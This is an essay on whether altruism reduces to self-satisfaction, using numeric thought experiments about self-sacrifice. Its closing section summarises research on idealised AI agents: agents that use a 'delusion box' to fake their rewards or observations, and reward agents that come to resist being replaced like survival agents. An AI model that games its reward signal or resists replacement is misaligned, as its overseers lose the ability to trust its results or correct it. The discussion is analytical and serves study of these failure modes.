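Yudkowsky's *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* describes a real conversation about pills like this. The futurist Greg Stock predicted that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery so much better than the real thing that nobody would bother with the work. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were possible, but said he would make sure never to take them. We would expect this answer from someone who values discoveries themselves, but a momentary agent might also refuse if it found the idea of the pill repulsive.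 For the test to work, the +12 has to include any disgust the agent feels at accepting, which raises the problem of how to measure that total without inferring it from the choice.

**Victims out of sight.** Suppose the agent can die to save either five strangers in front of it or 500 in another country whom it will never see. The direct-value agent saves the 500. The momentary agent makes whichever choice feels better, so if choosing to save the visible victims feels like +10 and choosing to save the distant ones feels like +1, it saves the five.

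The momentary agent might have feelings that grow with the number of lives saved, in which case it would save the 500 as well. Ainslie gives a reason to doubt that human feelings could keep growing this way. Even our sharpest senses distinguish only about 100 levels of intensity, and he thinks our sense of pleasure must be coarser. People can say at once that they would prefer a million and five units of pleasure to a million, but they do it by comparing the numbers rather than how the options feel. If saving 500 people already feels as good as anything can, saving 5,000 cannot feel any better. A momentary agent with a limited range of feeling would therefore be indifferent between some rescues that a direct-value agent would rank by the number of lives saved.

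Suppose the rescue requires two years of unpleasant training. Enrolling feels like −5, as does each year of training, and the final choice to carry out the rescue still feels like +10. Declining to enrol feels like −2. The direct-value agent enrols, since five lives are still worth more to it than its own. The momentary agent compares −5 with −2 and declines, even though it would die to save the strangers today. For the guilt-ridden lifetime agent, enrolling leads to a total of −5 − 10 + 10 = −5, which is better than the −42 for declining, so it trains.

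People train for years to become firefighters, which might seem to show that they are not momentary agents. The course handout *Altruism and hedonism* (2021) argues in a similar way against a hedonism of the present moment, on the grounds that everyone is familiar with enduring something unpleasant for the sake of later satisfaction. Ainslie would not find this conclusive. He holds that every plan has to pass through "the narrow neck of present willingness", and that future prospects motivate people only by changing how they feel now. On his account, a momentary agent will attend today's training if imagining the rescue makes it feel good enough, and will stop attending when the imagined scene no longer moves it.

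Failing to finish the training would not be decisive either. Ainslie imagines a bet in which people win ten years' income if they hold their breath until they pass out, and lose half a year's income if they fail. This would be harmless, but he doubts that people could be confident of winning, even if the prize were somebody's life. Someone could value five strangers' lives directly and still fail to make herself do what saving them requires. The formula for the direct-value agent leaves out this weakness, so an observer who used it to predict a person's behaviour would sometimes expect too much of her.

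**A rescue that the agent forgets.** Memory cannot matter to an agent that dies, so this case needs a rescue that the agent would survive. Suppose that saving the five would leave it with an injury that reduces its contentment from 5 units a year to 4 for the next 40 years. Normally, either lifetime agent would still save them, because the rescue is worth 10 + 160 = 170, compared with 118 or −42 for staying. But if the agent will immediately forget the episode whatever it chooses, staying brings no guilt and is worth −2 + 200 = 198, so both lifetime agents leave the strangers to die. The direct-value agent compares 8 with 3 and saves them. The momentary agent also saves them, because it feels its satisfaction before it forgets.

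Francis Hutcheson used forgetting for much the same purpose in the eighteenth century, in *The origin of our ideas of virtue or moral good*. He imagined God offering either to relieve a friend in great distress or to erase all memory of the friend's suffering. If people helped their friends only to end their own pain at seeing them suffer, Hutcheson argued, they would be equally ready to accept either offer. He expected readers to find that they were not. This is a good argument against the idea that compassion aims at relieving one's own later distress, but a weaker one against the momentary agent, which might help because deciding to abandon and forget a friend feels terrible at the time.

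In an example from the course handout, an only child moves to Australia and the parent never sees him again. In one version he lives and sends postcards, and in the other he dies but somebody arranges for postcards to keep arriving. If the postcards are equally welcome, both versions give the parent the same lifetime satisfaction, but a parent who values the child's life would much prefer the one in which he lives. If the parent were to choose between the versions, they would also have to forget the choice, because they would take no comfort from postcards they knew were false.

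**An offer to remove guilt.** The last offer lets the agent permanently remove its capacity for guilt before choosing. The original rescue is unchanged, but the offer distinguishes the guilt-ridden lifetime agent from the direct-value agent. The lifetime agent accepts. Staying is then worth −2 + 40 × 5 = 198, so it lets the strangers die, although it would have died for them without the offer. The direct-value agent gains nothing from accepting, because its formula doesn't include guilt, and it dies for the strangers whether or not it can feel guilty. It would refuse the offer if it thought it needed guilt to make itself act.

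The momentary agent accepts or refuses the change according to which feels better at that instant, without considering how the change will affect its later choice. When it faces that choice, it still feels +10 about the rescue and goes ahead. To make it behave differently from the direct-value agent, one would have to remove its satisfaction at helping instead.

The table shows what each agent does in each case and the numbers it compares, with the chosen option first.

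| Case | Direct-value | Momentary-satisfaction | Lifetime-satisfaction, guilt 2 | Lifetime-satisfaction, guilt 6 | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original choice | Dies (5 against 3) | Dies (10 against −2) | Stays (118 against 10) | Dies (10 against −42) | Weight given to later years, and how bad they would be |
| Pill for staying | Dies (5 against 3) | Stays (12 against 10) | Stays (132 against 10) | Dies (10 against −28) | Only the momentary agent will give up the rescue for one pleasant instant |
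| 500 unseen or five visible | Dies for the 500 (500 against 5) | Dies for the five (10 against 1) | Stays (118 against 10) | Dies for the five (10 against 1) | Lives and feelings favour different victims |
| Two years of training | Trains (5 against 3) | Declines (−2 against −5) | Declines (118 against −5) | Trains (−5 against −42) | The cost comes now and the rescue later |
| Survivable rescue, then forgetting | Rescues (8 against 3) | Rescues (10 against −2) | Stays (198 against 170) | Stays (198 against 170) | Forgetting prevents guilt |
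| Guilt removed beforehand | Dies (5 against 3) | Dies (10 against −2) | Stays (198 against 10) | Stays (198 against 10) | Guilt was the guilt-ridden agent's only reason to die |

No single offer in the table gives a different result for every agent. The pill separates the momentary agent from the direct-value agent, but the guilt-ridden lifetime agent still looks like an altruist. Removing guilt exposes the lifetime agent but not the momentary one. The choice between 500 unseen victims and five visible ones sets the direct-value agent apart from all the others, but only because the others feel so little about distant victims. If their feelings scaled with the number of victims, they would save the 500 too. An observer who did not know how the agents felt could instead test for both kinds of selfishness by offering both a strong enough pill and the removal of guilt.

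### Mixed motives

Most people probably value both other people's lives and their own satisfaction. Yudkowsky points out that if he takes ibuprofen while writing, he may value not having a headache both for its own sake and because it helps him write. To him, a scientific discovery has its full value only if it is genuine and somebody enjoys it. He would also refuse to live in a simulation, even if he could take a pill to forget that it was one.

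A mixed agent might add a tenth of its momentary satisfaction to the direct-value score. The rescue would then be worth 5 + 1 = 6, and staying 3 − 0.2 = 2.8. With the pill that makes staying feel like +12, staying is worth 4.2, so the agent still refuses. But it would accept a pill that made staying feel like anything above +30. A single refusal therefore shows that the agent cares about something besides satisfaction, but leaves open whether it also cares about satisfaction. To find out, we would have to raise the offer, as the narrator did with the stamp collector, until the agent accepts or the offer cannot go any higher.

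Hutcheson compared self-love and benevolence to two forces acting on one body, which may work together or against each other. If a man who does good also expects to profit, Hutcheson subtracts the good the man would not have done without the profit and credits the rest to benevolence. If helping is against the man's interests, Hutcheson adds the resistance the man had to overcome. By this rule, the mixed agent's rescue is entirely benevolent, because even without its satisfaction the agent would have compared 5 with 3 and died. Applying the rule requires knowing what the agent would have done in a situation that never arose.

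### When the satisfaction arrives

So far, the momentary agent has felt its satisfaction at the instant of choosing. People who explain self-sacrifice by instantaneous pleasure are not always so definite about the timing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on hedonism suggests that the soldier might be motivated by the afterlife or by "a half-second's sweet pleasure" in his own heroism. It also suggests that a parent who gives his child a good start in life might enjoy having the intention to do so, or might expect that having it now will bring him pleasure later.

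If the pleasure comes from forming the intention, the soldier feels it before the grenade goes off, and the original calculation holds. But if the pleasure comes from seeing his comrades safe, and the grenade kills him first, he never feels it. If choosing to jump then produces only terror, at −8, and choosing to stay still feels like −2, a momentary agent stays still.

A pleasure that arrives half a second after the choice, while the soldier is still alive, does not help either. The momentary agent gives no weight to anything after the instant of choosing. The lifetime agent counts that half-second, but it also counts the 40 years it would have had by staying. If each of those years carried 2 units of guilt, the pleasure of heroism and the satisfaction of choosing would have to total more than 118 for this agent to jump, almost 40 times the value of an ordinary year. An agent that counted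 only the next second would jump for the half-second of pleasure, but it would stay if told that the grenade had a faster fuse. The direct-value agent would jump with either fuse, as long as its body still shielded the others.

The phrase "he did it for the momentary satisfaction" therefore covers several motives, which lead to different predictions about what a soldier facing the same grenade would do. Before learning what the soldier did, anyone who offers this explanation should specify when the satisfaction arrives.

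The numbers here are stipulated so, like the fable, they aren't evidence about real people. They do show that the motives can be told apart by behavior, because any two of the agents act differently in at least one case in the table. Which motive a particular person has is a factual question. The article on hedonism observes that being able to tell a story in which the soldier acted for pleasure is no reason to believe it. A story in which he acted for his comrades needs evidence just as much.

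When Hutcheson and Yudkowsky report what they would choose, or ask readers what they would choose, sincere answers are some evidence about the people who give them. But nobody has had to choose between curing a friend and forgetting him, and people often deceive themselves about their motives, as Feinberg concedes to the cynics. Psychologists have had to use milder options, such as a chance to leave the room.

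## Whether satisfaction in the act of choosing can be tested

The example stipulated that the momentary-satisfaction agent felt +10 on choosing the rescue. When people say that a real soldier must have found dying more satisfying than staying, their only evidence is usually that he died. They then use the satisfaction to explain his death. Whether this explains anything depends on what they mean by "satisfying".

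### A feeling or a ranking

They may mean that satisfaction is a feeling, such as pride or relief, that has a certain strength whether or not the soldier acts on it. In that case, their claim could be wrong. If researchers could measure the feeling in people's brains while they weighed two options, the claim would predict that everyone picks the option with the higher reading. If people often picked the lower one, we would have to give up the claim, at least for them.

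A perfect match would be good evidence but not proof, because the feeling might still be a by-product. To find out, researchers would have to change the feeling, as the pill for staying did, while leaving the soldier's beliefs and other concerns alone. This would be difficult with a real drug, since anything that dulled the satisfaction of helping people might also dull concern for them.

Alternatively, "satisfying" may mean only that the option ranked highest. We can then write, for any system at all,

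S(a) = 1 if *a* is what it does, and 0 otherwise.

Every system always does whatever has the highest S, whether it is a soldier who jumps, a soldier who stays, or a falling rock. Since no action could conflict with this claim, it gives us no reason to expect one action rather than another. The philosophers in Soares's fable made their theory equally impossible to refute by adding micro-stampyness.

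We can predict slightly more from the ranking if it must stay the same from one choice to the next. Someone who would rather jump than run, and rather run than stand still, should then prefer jumping to standing still. But an agent that ranks its options by the number of lives saved is consistent in the same way, so consistency is not evidence that an agent ranks its options by satisfaction.

Feinberg finds the same ambiguity in ordinary talk about satisfying a desire. Sometimes it means a feeling of contentment, which people often lack even when they get exactly what they wanted, and sometimes only that the desired thing has come about. In the second sense, everyone who gets what they want is satisfied by definition, so we learn nothing about what they wanted. Redefining "motivated" to mean "aimed at pleasure" is no better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on hedonism compares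 this to Humpty Dumpty making words mean whatever he chooses, and points out that critics could ask the original question again in different words.

There is some evidence that people can want something without enjoying it much. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, describes patients with Parkinson's disease who compulsively want more of the drug L-DOPA, although they don't greatly enjoy it and may know this. He also cites the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's hypothesis that people keep wanting addictive drugs long after the pleasure of taking them has faded. Wanting seems to depend on a dopamine pathway, and enjoying on opioid and endocannabinoid receptors. If "pleasure" meant whatever people choose, we couldn't use the word to describe what these patients lack.

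The patients don't refute the claim about satisfaction at the moment of choosing, because the enjoyment they lack would come afterwards. Garson adds that nobody seems to have documented a person who strongly wants something while believing it will bring no pleasure.

### Whose motive it is and what it aims at

One traditional argument for universal selfishness, which doesn't rely on feelings, is that every motive I act on is mine, so whenever I act I am pursuing something for myself. Feinberg objects that this infers a factual claim from a truism. Every voluntary act comes from the agent's own motive, but that doesn't make the motive selfish, because selfishness depends on what the motive aims at. The direct-value agent and the momentary agent each act on their own utility function, but only the momentary agent would take a pill and let the strangers die.

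The eighteenth-century bishop and moral philosopher Joseph Butler made a similar point in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*. If we call every affection self-love because it belongs to the person who has it, no creature can act from anything but self-love. But we would then need new words to distinguish a man who coolly calculates his own advantage from one who "runs upon certain ruin" to help a friend or harm an enemy. Butler didn't mind which words people used, as long as they still recognized this difference.

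These objections remove a bad reason for believing that everyone is selfish, but they don't show that anyone is unselfish, because all of people's motives might still aim at their own pleasure.

Butler's more ambitious argument tries to show that desires couldn't all aim at pleasure. People enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone, Butler argues, because they have an appetite for food and none for stones. The appetite therefore comes before the pleasure, and it is an appetite for food rather than for the pleasure of eating. If Butler is right, a soldier who takes pleasure in his comrades' survival must already have wanted them to survive.

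Feinberg extends the argument with an imaginary man called Jones, who has no interest in knowledge, nature, art, sport, work or other people. His only desire is to be happy. Feinberg thinks Jones is bound to be disappointed, because he has nothing to be happy about.

The argument works well for pleasure that consists in getting what one wanted, but not for every pleasure. Someone who had never wanted a hot bath might still enjoy one, and then want another for the feeling. A person might discover the pleasure of helping in the same way.

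According to the Stanford Encyclopedia article, hedonists can also grant Butler that people desire food, fame and the good of their friends, but reply that these desires are all instrumental, because people expect pleasure from fulfilling them. Butler's argument counts against the view that pleasure is the object of *every* desire, but it doesn't establish that the soldier's desire for his comrades to live is ultimate.

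Feinberg thinks another argument refutes psychological hedonism altogether. If "pleasure" means pleasant sensations, such as sweetness or the warmth of the sun, the theory is testable but false. He finds it incredible that Christian martyrs walked towards the lions in pursuit of such sensations, or that Russian soldiers at Stalingrad sought them by setting themselves alight and throwing themselves at German tanks. If "pleasure" means the satisfaction of getting what one wants, the theory leads to an infinite regress, because people would desire only the satisfaction of their desires, which are themselves desires for satisfaction, and so on.

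This leaves out feelings such as pride, which are neither bodily sensations nor defined as the satisfaction of a desire. A momentary agent could choose by such a feeling without a regress, because the feeling need not be the satisfaction *of* anything. The martyrs are not a counterexample to this theory either, since they may have felt intense joy in their faith as they chose to die, though whether they did is a question of fact.

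Butler also observes that benevolence as a virtue is gratified by the awareness of trying to do good, while benevolence as a natural affection is gratified only when the other person benefits. We could tell these apart by offering a rescuer a choice between a dangerous attempt with a 10% chance of success and an easy one with a 90% chance. A rescuer who wants the people to survive will choose the easy attempt. One who wants to be aware of having tried has no reason to prefer it, and might choose the dangerous one because it requires more effort.

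### A pleasant idea and the idea of pleasure

Moritz Schlick (1939), in *Problems of Ethics*, regards ethics as a factual science, so he considers why people act a question for psychology. He distinguishes two meanings of "acting for pleasure". The person may be moved by the idea of a future pleasure, or by an idea that is pleasant now, whatever its content. A soldier may find it pleasant to think of his comrades going home to their families, even though he expects to be dead and feel nothing by then.

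In the German text, published in *Lebensweisheit. Versuch einer Glückseligkeitslehre. Fragen der Ethik*, Schlick applies his law of motivation to sacrifice and then to heroism, so he doesn't treat a hero's death as an exception to it. He also discusses egoism as a lack of consideration for others, and denies that it is the will to pleasure. A soldier moved by a pleasant thought of his comrades is therefore not an egoist just because the thought is pleasant.

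This distinction answers the common objection that heroes cannot act for pleasure because they will not be alive to enjoy it. They need only find an idea pleasant while they are still alive. The distinction also suggests a better test, which is to slip the pill for staying into the soldier's coffee. If it were offered openly, he might refuse it simply because the thought of taking it is horrible. Once he has unknowingly taken it, the idea of staying becomes the more pleasant one. He will then stay if he is moved by whichever idea is more pleasant now, but a direct-value agent would carry out the rescue anyway.

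Schlick insists that his law is not empty. That depends on whether we can tell how pleasant an idea is without looking at what the person does. The Stanford Encyclopedia article lists him among writers who hold, with various qualifications, that pleasure has a felt quality, and on that view we can. However, his word for pleasure was *Lust*, which can indicate both pleasant feelings and pleasant satisfaction, according to Leinfellner (1985) in *A reconstruction of Schlick's psycho-sociological ethics*. If *Lust* were taken to cover anything that wins out in a choice, the law would be a tautology again.

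Even if the law is true, the soldier's motive could still be his comrades' survival. Pleasantness would explain why one idea prevailed over another, but the content of that idea was his comrades alive.

### Garson's two kinds of hedonism

Justin Garson separates what a desire is for from what keeps it in place. *Inferential hedonism*, his name for the traditional theory, is about what desires are for. It holds that people ultimately desire only their own pleasure, and want anything else only because they believe it will contribute to that pleasure. The name refers to the inference from "this would please me" to "I want this".

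According to *reinforcement hedonism*, ultimate desires can be about anything, including other people's welfare, but they persist only because they are actually associated with pleasure, whatever the person believes about that association. A mother may want her child to be safe for the child's own sake. But if neither the child's safety nor the thought of it ever gave her pleasure, the theory predicts that she would eventually stop wanting it.

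The pleasure doesn't have to come from fulfilling the desire. A monk may want sex all his life without having any, and Garson suggests that the desire lasts because he enjoys imagining sex. Someone may want revenge and enjoy thinking about it while knowing that they probably wouldn't enjoy the revenge itself.

Suppose Ruth visits a lonely neighbour every week and has always enjoyed it. She has no other reason to go, such as avoiding guilt or pleasing her family. Her doctor then tells her, correctly, that a new medicine will prevent her from getting any pleasure from the visits or from thinking about them. According to inferential hedonism, she wanted to help only because she expected to enjoy it, so she stops wanting to as soon as she believes the doctor. According to reinforcement hedonism, the news alone doesn't remove her desire, so she goes next week as usual, but the desire weakens with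 each visit she doesn't enjoy.

We can give the desire a strength of 10 and suppose that each joyless visit reduces it by a fifth. After *n* visits its strength is

10 × 0.8ⁿ.

If Ruth goes whenever the strength is above 2, she makes eight more visits and misses the ninth. The numbers are invented, but any gradual decline in her desire would differ from her stopping on the day of the news. Her desire might not weaken at all if something other than pleasure maintained it.

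Changing what Ruth believes separately from what she feels gives two further tests.

| Case | Inferential hedonism | Reinforcement hedonism | Desire maintained by something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| She learns, correctly, that helping will bring no pleasure | Stops at once | Continues at first, then gradually stops | Continues |
| She believes this, but it is false | Stops at once | Continues, because helping still pleases her | Continues |
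| Helping stops pleasing her, but she expects it to please her next time | Continues while she expects this | Gradually stops | Continues |

Garson finds support for reinforcement hedonism in the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson's work on rats. In one experiment, a rat drank sugar water and Dickinson made it feel sick several hours later. The rat still went after sugar water the next time, apparently unaware that drinking it would now make it feel sick. It quickly stopped seeking sugar water, but only after it tasted it again and immediately felt sick. Dickinson concludes that pleasure and pain adjust the value an animal places on its goals, so that those goals serve its bodily needs.

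As Garson concedes, this experiment doesn't rule out inferential hedonism. A defender could say that the rat expected the sugar water to be pleasant, then changed its mind after tasting it. The rat's expectations and experiences changed together. A person like Ruth would be a better test subject because someone can tell her what to expect before she experiences it.

Garson also considers whether reinforcement hedonism is empty, since its supporters could call whatever reinforces desires "pleasure". He admits that he has no precise definition of pleasure and leaves that to further research. But he says the theory would be undermined if we discovered that some common cause, perhaps a dopamine signal, produces both the pleasure and the reinforcement while the pleasure itself does nothing. He has no argument that pleasure is the *only* thing that maintains ultimate desires, and considers this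 the strongest objection to his view.

Reinforcement hedonism doesn't change what we should predict in a single fatal rescue. Someone who has come to want other people's survival for its own sake will die for them even after learning that the choice will bring no pleasure, because the desire has no time to fade. At that moment she is a direct-value agent, whatever sustained the desire before. But the theory predicts that the desire would fade over two years of training if neither the training nor the thought of the rescue gave her any pleasure. Pleasure can therefore maintain her concern for others even though she cares about them for their own sake.

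### When getting what one wants is defined as one's own good

The claim that everyone acts selfishly can also become true by definition without any mention of pleasure. Some philosophers have held that a person's good is whatever that person most wants, all things considered. Overvold (1980), in *Self-Interest and the Concept of Self-Sacrifice*, argues that this makes self-sacrifice impossible. Self-sacrifice requires acting voluntarily, knowingly and against your own interest. But if you act voluntarily, you do what you most want to do, and if you are also well informed, the theory implies that your act is in your interest and so is not self-sacrifice.

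Overvold's example is a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. He has little money but a large life insurance policy, so he arranges his own death to look like an accident. His sons go to college and have happy lives. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, adds that if the father had lived, he would have had a long and satisfying life with occasional guilt. He clearly gave up something good for his sons, but the theory implies that he did what was best for himself.

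Here "he acted in his own interest" is as empty as "he did what satisfied him most", because it would be true of the father whether he died or lived, as long as he knew what he was doing.

Heathwood thinks we should consider all the desires the father would have during each life, and that it is a mistake to ask which life he prefers when he makes the decision. The better life for him is the one with the greater balance of satisfied over frustrated desires, with stronger desires given more weight. A desire is satisfied if what he wants comes about, whether or not he feels satisfied. His present desires count, but no more than equally strong desires he will have in 20 years.

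We can try this on the fatal rescue by writing the value of a life to the person who lives it as

W = (total strength of satisfied desires) − (total strength of frustrated desires).

Suppose a rescuer can save five strangers only by dying. His desire that they live has a strength of 30, and his desire to live himself has a strength of 10. If he stays, he will live another 40 years, each with a balance of +3. The rescue is then worth 30 − 10 = 20 to him, and staying is worth 10 − 30 + 40 × 3 = 100. He prefers the rescue because he now wants the strangers' survival more than his own, but staying would be much better for him, so his death is a genuine self-sacrifice. We can also infer that he did not choose by what was best for him, since a well-informed agent that did so would have stayed.

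One drawback of this reply is that it implies a rescuer can give up good years of life without making a sacrifice. If he is old and has only three years left, staying is worth 10 − 30 + 9 = −11, so dying is better for him. The same is true whenever he has 13 years or fewer left. Greater concern for the strangers also reduces what he sacrifices. If his desire that they live has a strength of 70, and he has 40 years left, both options are worth 60 to him. If he cares any more than that, dying is better for him.

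Heathwood accepts a result like this for someone who gives to charity and would have felt so guilty about not giving that he would have been worse off. In Heathwood's view, the donor makes no literal sacrifice but still deserves praise. This is plausible for the donor, but harder to accept for an old man who would have enjoyed his last three years.

Overvold's solution was to count only desires that involve the person himself, which would exclude the rescuer's desire for the strangers to live. On the numbers above, dying would then be a sacrifice even with three years left. Heathwood rejects this restriction because it ignores things that seem to matter to how well a life goes. If a woman wants above all for her team to win tonight, and it wins, that is good for her.

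Critics might still object that the reply works only because the rescuer gives up a long future. Heathwood considers Alice, who badly wants to go dancing on Friday night but decides to help at a soup kitchen. The rest of her life will be the same either way. Since she stays at the soup kitchen all evening, it seems she must want to be there more than at the disco, and so gets more desire satisfaction there.

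He replies that this compares the wrong desires. To judge the evening at the disco, we need to know what Alice would want if she were there. She would probably want to keep dancing with her partner and hear the song playing, and she would probably think less about the soup kitchen. The disco could then be better for her even though she prefers not to go. If we assume instead that she would spend the whole evening wishing she were at the soup kitchen, it is no longer obvious that she gives anything up by helping there.

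Heathwood's reply requires that people can knowingly prefer a life that satisfies fewer of their desires. He points out that somebody may avoid the dentist despite knowing vividly that a visit would better satisfy his desires in the long run. That could be weakness of will, so he adds a case that isn't. An evil genius gives a good Samaritan a choice between two lives. In one, she has luxury and wants it, while everyone else is miserable and she has no desire to help them. In the other, she toils and wishes she didn't have to, while everyone else flourishes and she doesn't care that they do. The life of luxury would satisfy far more of her desires, partly because the genius would change them to fit, but she chooses the life of toil.

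## Idealised agents that can fake their inputs or die

We can only guess which life a real Samaritan would choose, but for an agent defined entirely by equations, we can write down what it values and work out what it will do. Computer scientists have used such agents to study two situations that help distinguish motives, one in which the agent can fake the thing it values and one in which it can die.

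### One planning rule and four things to value

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) compares four agents that plan in the same way. All four are based on AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, discards the ones that its experience contradicts, and gives shorter programs more weight.

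After any history *h* of actions and observations, each agent takes the action *a* with the highest V(ha), where

V(ha) = Σ P(o | ha) × V(hao)

V(h) = w × u(h) + max V(ha).

The sum runs over the observations *o* that might follow the action, and the maximum over the actions available next. The utility function *u* gives each history a number, and *w* is the weight the agent gives to that moment at the time it chooses. The agent lists what it might observe after each action and how probable each observation is. For each observation, it adds the resulting utility to the value of its best next action, and it continues as far ahead as it gives any weight to. The chess program's search works similarly, but uses the opponent's best reply in place of the probabilities.

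The agents differ only in u and w:

- The *reward agent* receives a number between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and its utility is the latest number. It adds up these rewards over a fixed number of future steps, so it resembles the lifetime-satisfaction agent, though it need not feel anything.
- The *goal agent* gets a utility of 1, once only, when its observations pass a test that its designer chose. Each step of delay halves what this is worth.
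- The *prediction agent* gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation.
- The *knowledge agent* gets more utility the less probable its history seemed beforehand, so it looks for observations that rule out as many theories about its surroundings as possible.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau then place a device, which they call the *delusion box*, between the world and the agent's senses. At first the box passes everything on unchanged, but with each action the agent can also send it a program that rewrites the observations before they arrive. The box stands for any shortcut that lets an agent fake its inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its rewards.

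Suppose a designer rewards a reward agent for pulling drowning strangers out of a lake. The agent behaves like a lifeguard unless it has a box, which lets it set its reward to 1 at every step and leave the strangers in the water, much as the momentary agent did when it took the pill for staying.

We can calculate how sure the agent must be that the box exists before it switches. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and *r* the average reward it expects without using it. If it tries the box, it gets 1 per step if the box exists and, at worst, nothing if it doesn't, so trying is worth at least P. If it ignores the box, it gets *r* if the box exists and, at best, 1 if it doesn't, so ignoring is worth at most P × r + (1 − P). The agent is certain to prefer the box once

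P > P × r + 1 − P, which rearranges to P > 1/(2 − r).

If *r* is 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or two thirds. At a probability of 0.7, for example, trying the box is worth at least 0.7 and ignoring it at most 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65. An agent that already averages 0.9 may not switch until it is 91% sure that the box exists. These thresholds are upper limits, because the calculation assumes the worst about trying the box and the best about ignoring it. If the agent expects 0.5 from ignoring the box whether or not it exists, it switches at a probability of one half. Exploring can make the agent almost certain that the box exists, so it eventually switches for any *r* below 1.

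Ring and Orseau define the goal agent's goal in terms of its observations, not the state of the world, even though this agent sounds more like someone who cares about the strangers. A designer who wanted five people safe on the shore would have to specify something like "the camera shows five people on the shore". If three frames of fake video would meet this goal and a real rescue would take ten steps, faking the video is worth at least P × 2⁻³ and the rescue at most 2⁻¹⁰. The agent therefore fakes the video if P exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1%. Until a fake is quicker, we would expect the same rescues whether we said the agent wants the people to be safe or wants to see them safe.

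The prediction agent uses the box too, because a stream of identical observations is easier to predict than the real world. Ring and Orseau compare the box to drug use. They think the comparison fits the goal and prediction agents best, because these two have to replace what they see with something false, while the reward agent can fake its reward and still observe everything else.

Only the knowledge agent has no lasting use for the box, since it learns almost nothing from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking design may be the best one for a general artificial intelligence. That seems too generous, because this agent would watch the strangers closely but save them only if it expected to learn more by doing so. Its refusal to keep using the box shows that it values something the box can't supply, but doesn't show that it values anyone's life.

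### When the environment can rewrite the agent

The agents so far could not die, but Ring and Orseau next put the agent's program inside the environment, which can read and overwrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever program is stored there. An agent "dies" when something replaces its program with one that does not pursue the agent's utility.

They also define a *survival agent*, which gets a utility of 1 at each step when its original program is intact and 0 otherwise. They compare it with a reward agent whose delusion box lets it fake its reward while still seeing the world. The only program that can replace the reward agent's own is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output a reward of 0. Both agents know exactly how the environment works, so neither has anything to learn.

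The reward agent can give itself a reward of 1 as long as its program is intact, but the reward is always 0 once the simpleton has taken over. Its reward is therefore 1 at exactly the steps when the original program is intact, which makes its utility function identical to the survival agent's. Since both agents look equally far ahead, the best reward agent acts exactly like the best survival agent.

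This removes any reason the reward agent had to risk itself for others. Suppose it looks 40 steps ahead, and rescuing strangers from drowning carries a 1% chance that the simpleton will replace it immediately. Without a box, it averages a reward of 0.5 per step, and its designer offers the full reward of 1 for two steps if it rescues them. It would gain 1 from the rescue and lose an expected 0.01 × 40 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it goes. With the box, it already receives the maximum, so it would gain nothing and lose an expected 0.4. It therefore lets the strangers drown, and would drown them itself if that made its program any safer. It would still protect people whom it needed to keep its hardware running.

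Ring and Orseau think that real reward agents would behave like this in many circumstances, but whether they act like survival agents depends on what the replacement does. If the simpleton left the box set to 1, the reward agent would have no reason to resist being replaced, while the survival agent would still resist. Wanting reward and wanting to survive are different motives that lead to the same actions under the conditions Ring and Orseau describe.

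The other agents have a harder choice. Using the box blinds the goal and prediction agents to approaching threats. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal agent might first look for a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The knowledge agent must survive to keep learning, but it is not equivalent to a survival agent, because staying intact does not in itself teach it anything.

### Why death counts as zero

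In the thought experiment about the five strangers, enough guilt could make the lifetime agent's remaining years worse than death. This cannot happen to Ring and Orseau's reward agent, because its rewards never fall below 0. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that whether an agent seeks or avoids death can depend on this choice of reward scale.

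Their argument starts from the fact that the probabilities AIXI gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. This happens because some of the programs it considers stop producing output, and no general method can identify and remove them all. If AIXI gives 0.6 to one observation and 0.3 to the only other, Martin and his co-authors interpret the missing 0.1 as the chance that no observation arrives. They call this death, because the agent chooses each action in response to its latest observation and can never act again without a new one.

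Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI values death exactly as it would value a permanent state with a reward of 0, although its definition assigns no reward to death. A dead agent collects no more rewards, so its total is the same as if every later reward were 0.

Suppose the agent can either stay alive for ten steps with a reward of 0.5 each, for a total of 5, or die at once, for a total of 0. It stays alive. If we subtract 1 from the reward for each step, staying alive is worth −5 and death is still worth 0, so the agent kills itself. The theorems generalise this result. If rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain immediate death whenever some alternative has any value. If rewards are always negative, the agent seeks certain immediate death.

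In ordinary models, subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change which option is best. The probabilities add up to 1, so every option goes on for the same number of steps, and every total falls by the same amount. If such a model includes death, it is a state like any other, and its reward also drops, from 0 to −1. The table adds a third option to show what this means for self-sacrifice, in which the agent spends one step on a rescue, with a reward of 0.9, and then dies.

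| Option | Original rewards | Subtract 1, but death stays at 0 | Subtract 1 from everything, including death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay alive | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| Rescue, then die | 0.9 | −0.1 | −9.1 |
| Die at once | 0 | 0 | −10 |

In the middle column, the agent prefers dying without rescuing anyone to dying in the rescue, and prefers either to living. Somebody who saw only the last two options might mistake its choice for heroism. Offering a quick death with no rescue is therefore a good test for this motive, since a direct-value agent would still save the strangers.

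The same effect occurs in systems that people train. According to *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023), standard practice is to value whatever follows the end of an episode at zero. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that when a system learns a reward function from demonstrations and the learned rewards are always positive, it tends to prolong the episode even when it should be finishing a task. If the rewards are always negative, it tends to end the episode as soon as possible. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests, includes a small environment for detecting this bias. The learner can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version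 and −1 in the other. A learner biased towards ending early does well in the second version because of its bias, whether or not it has learned the correct rewards.

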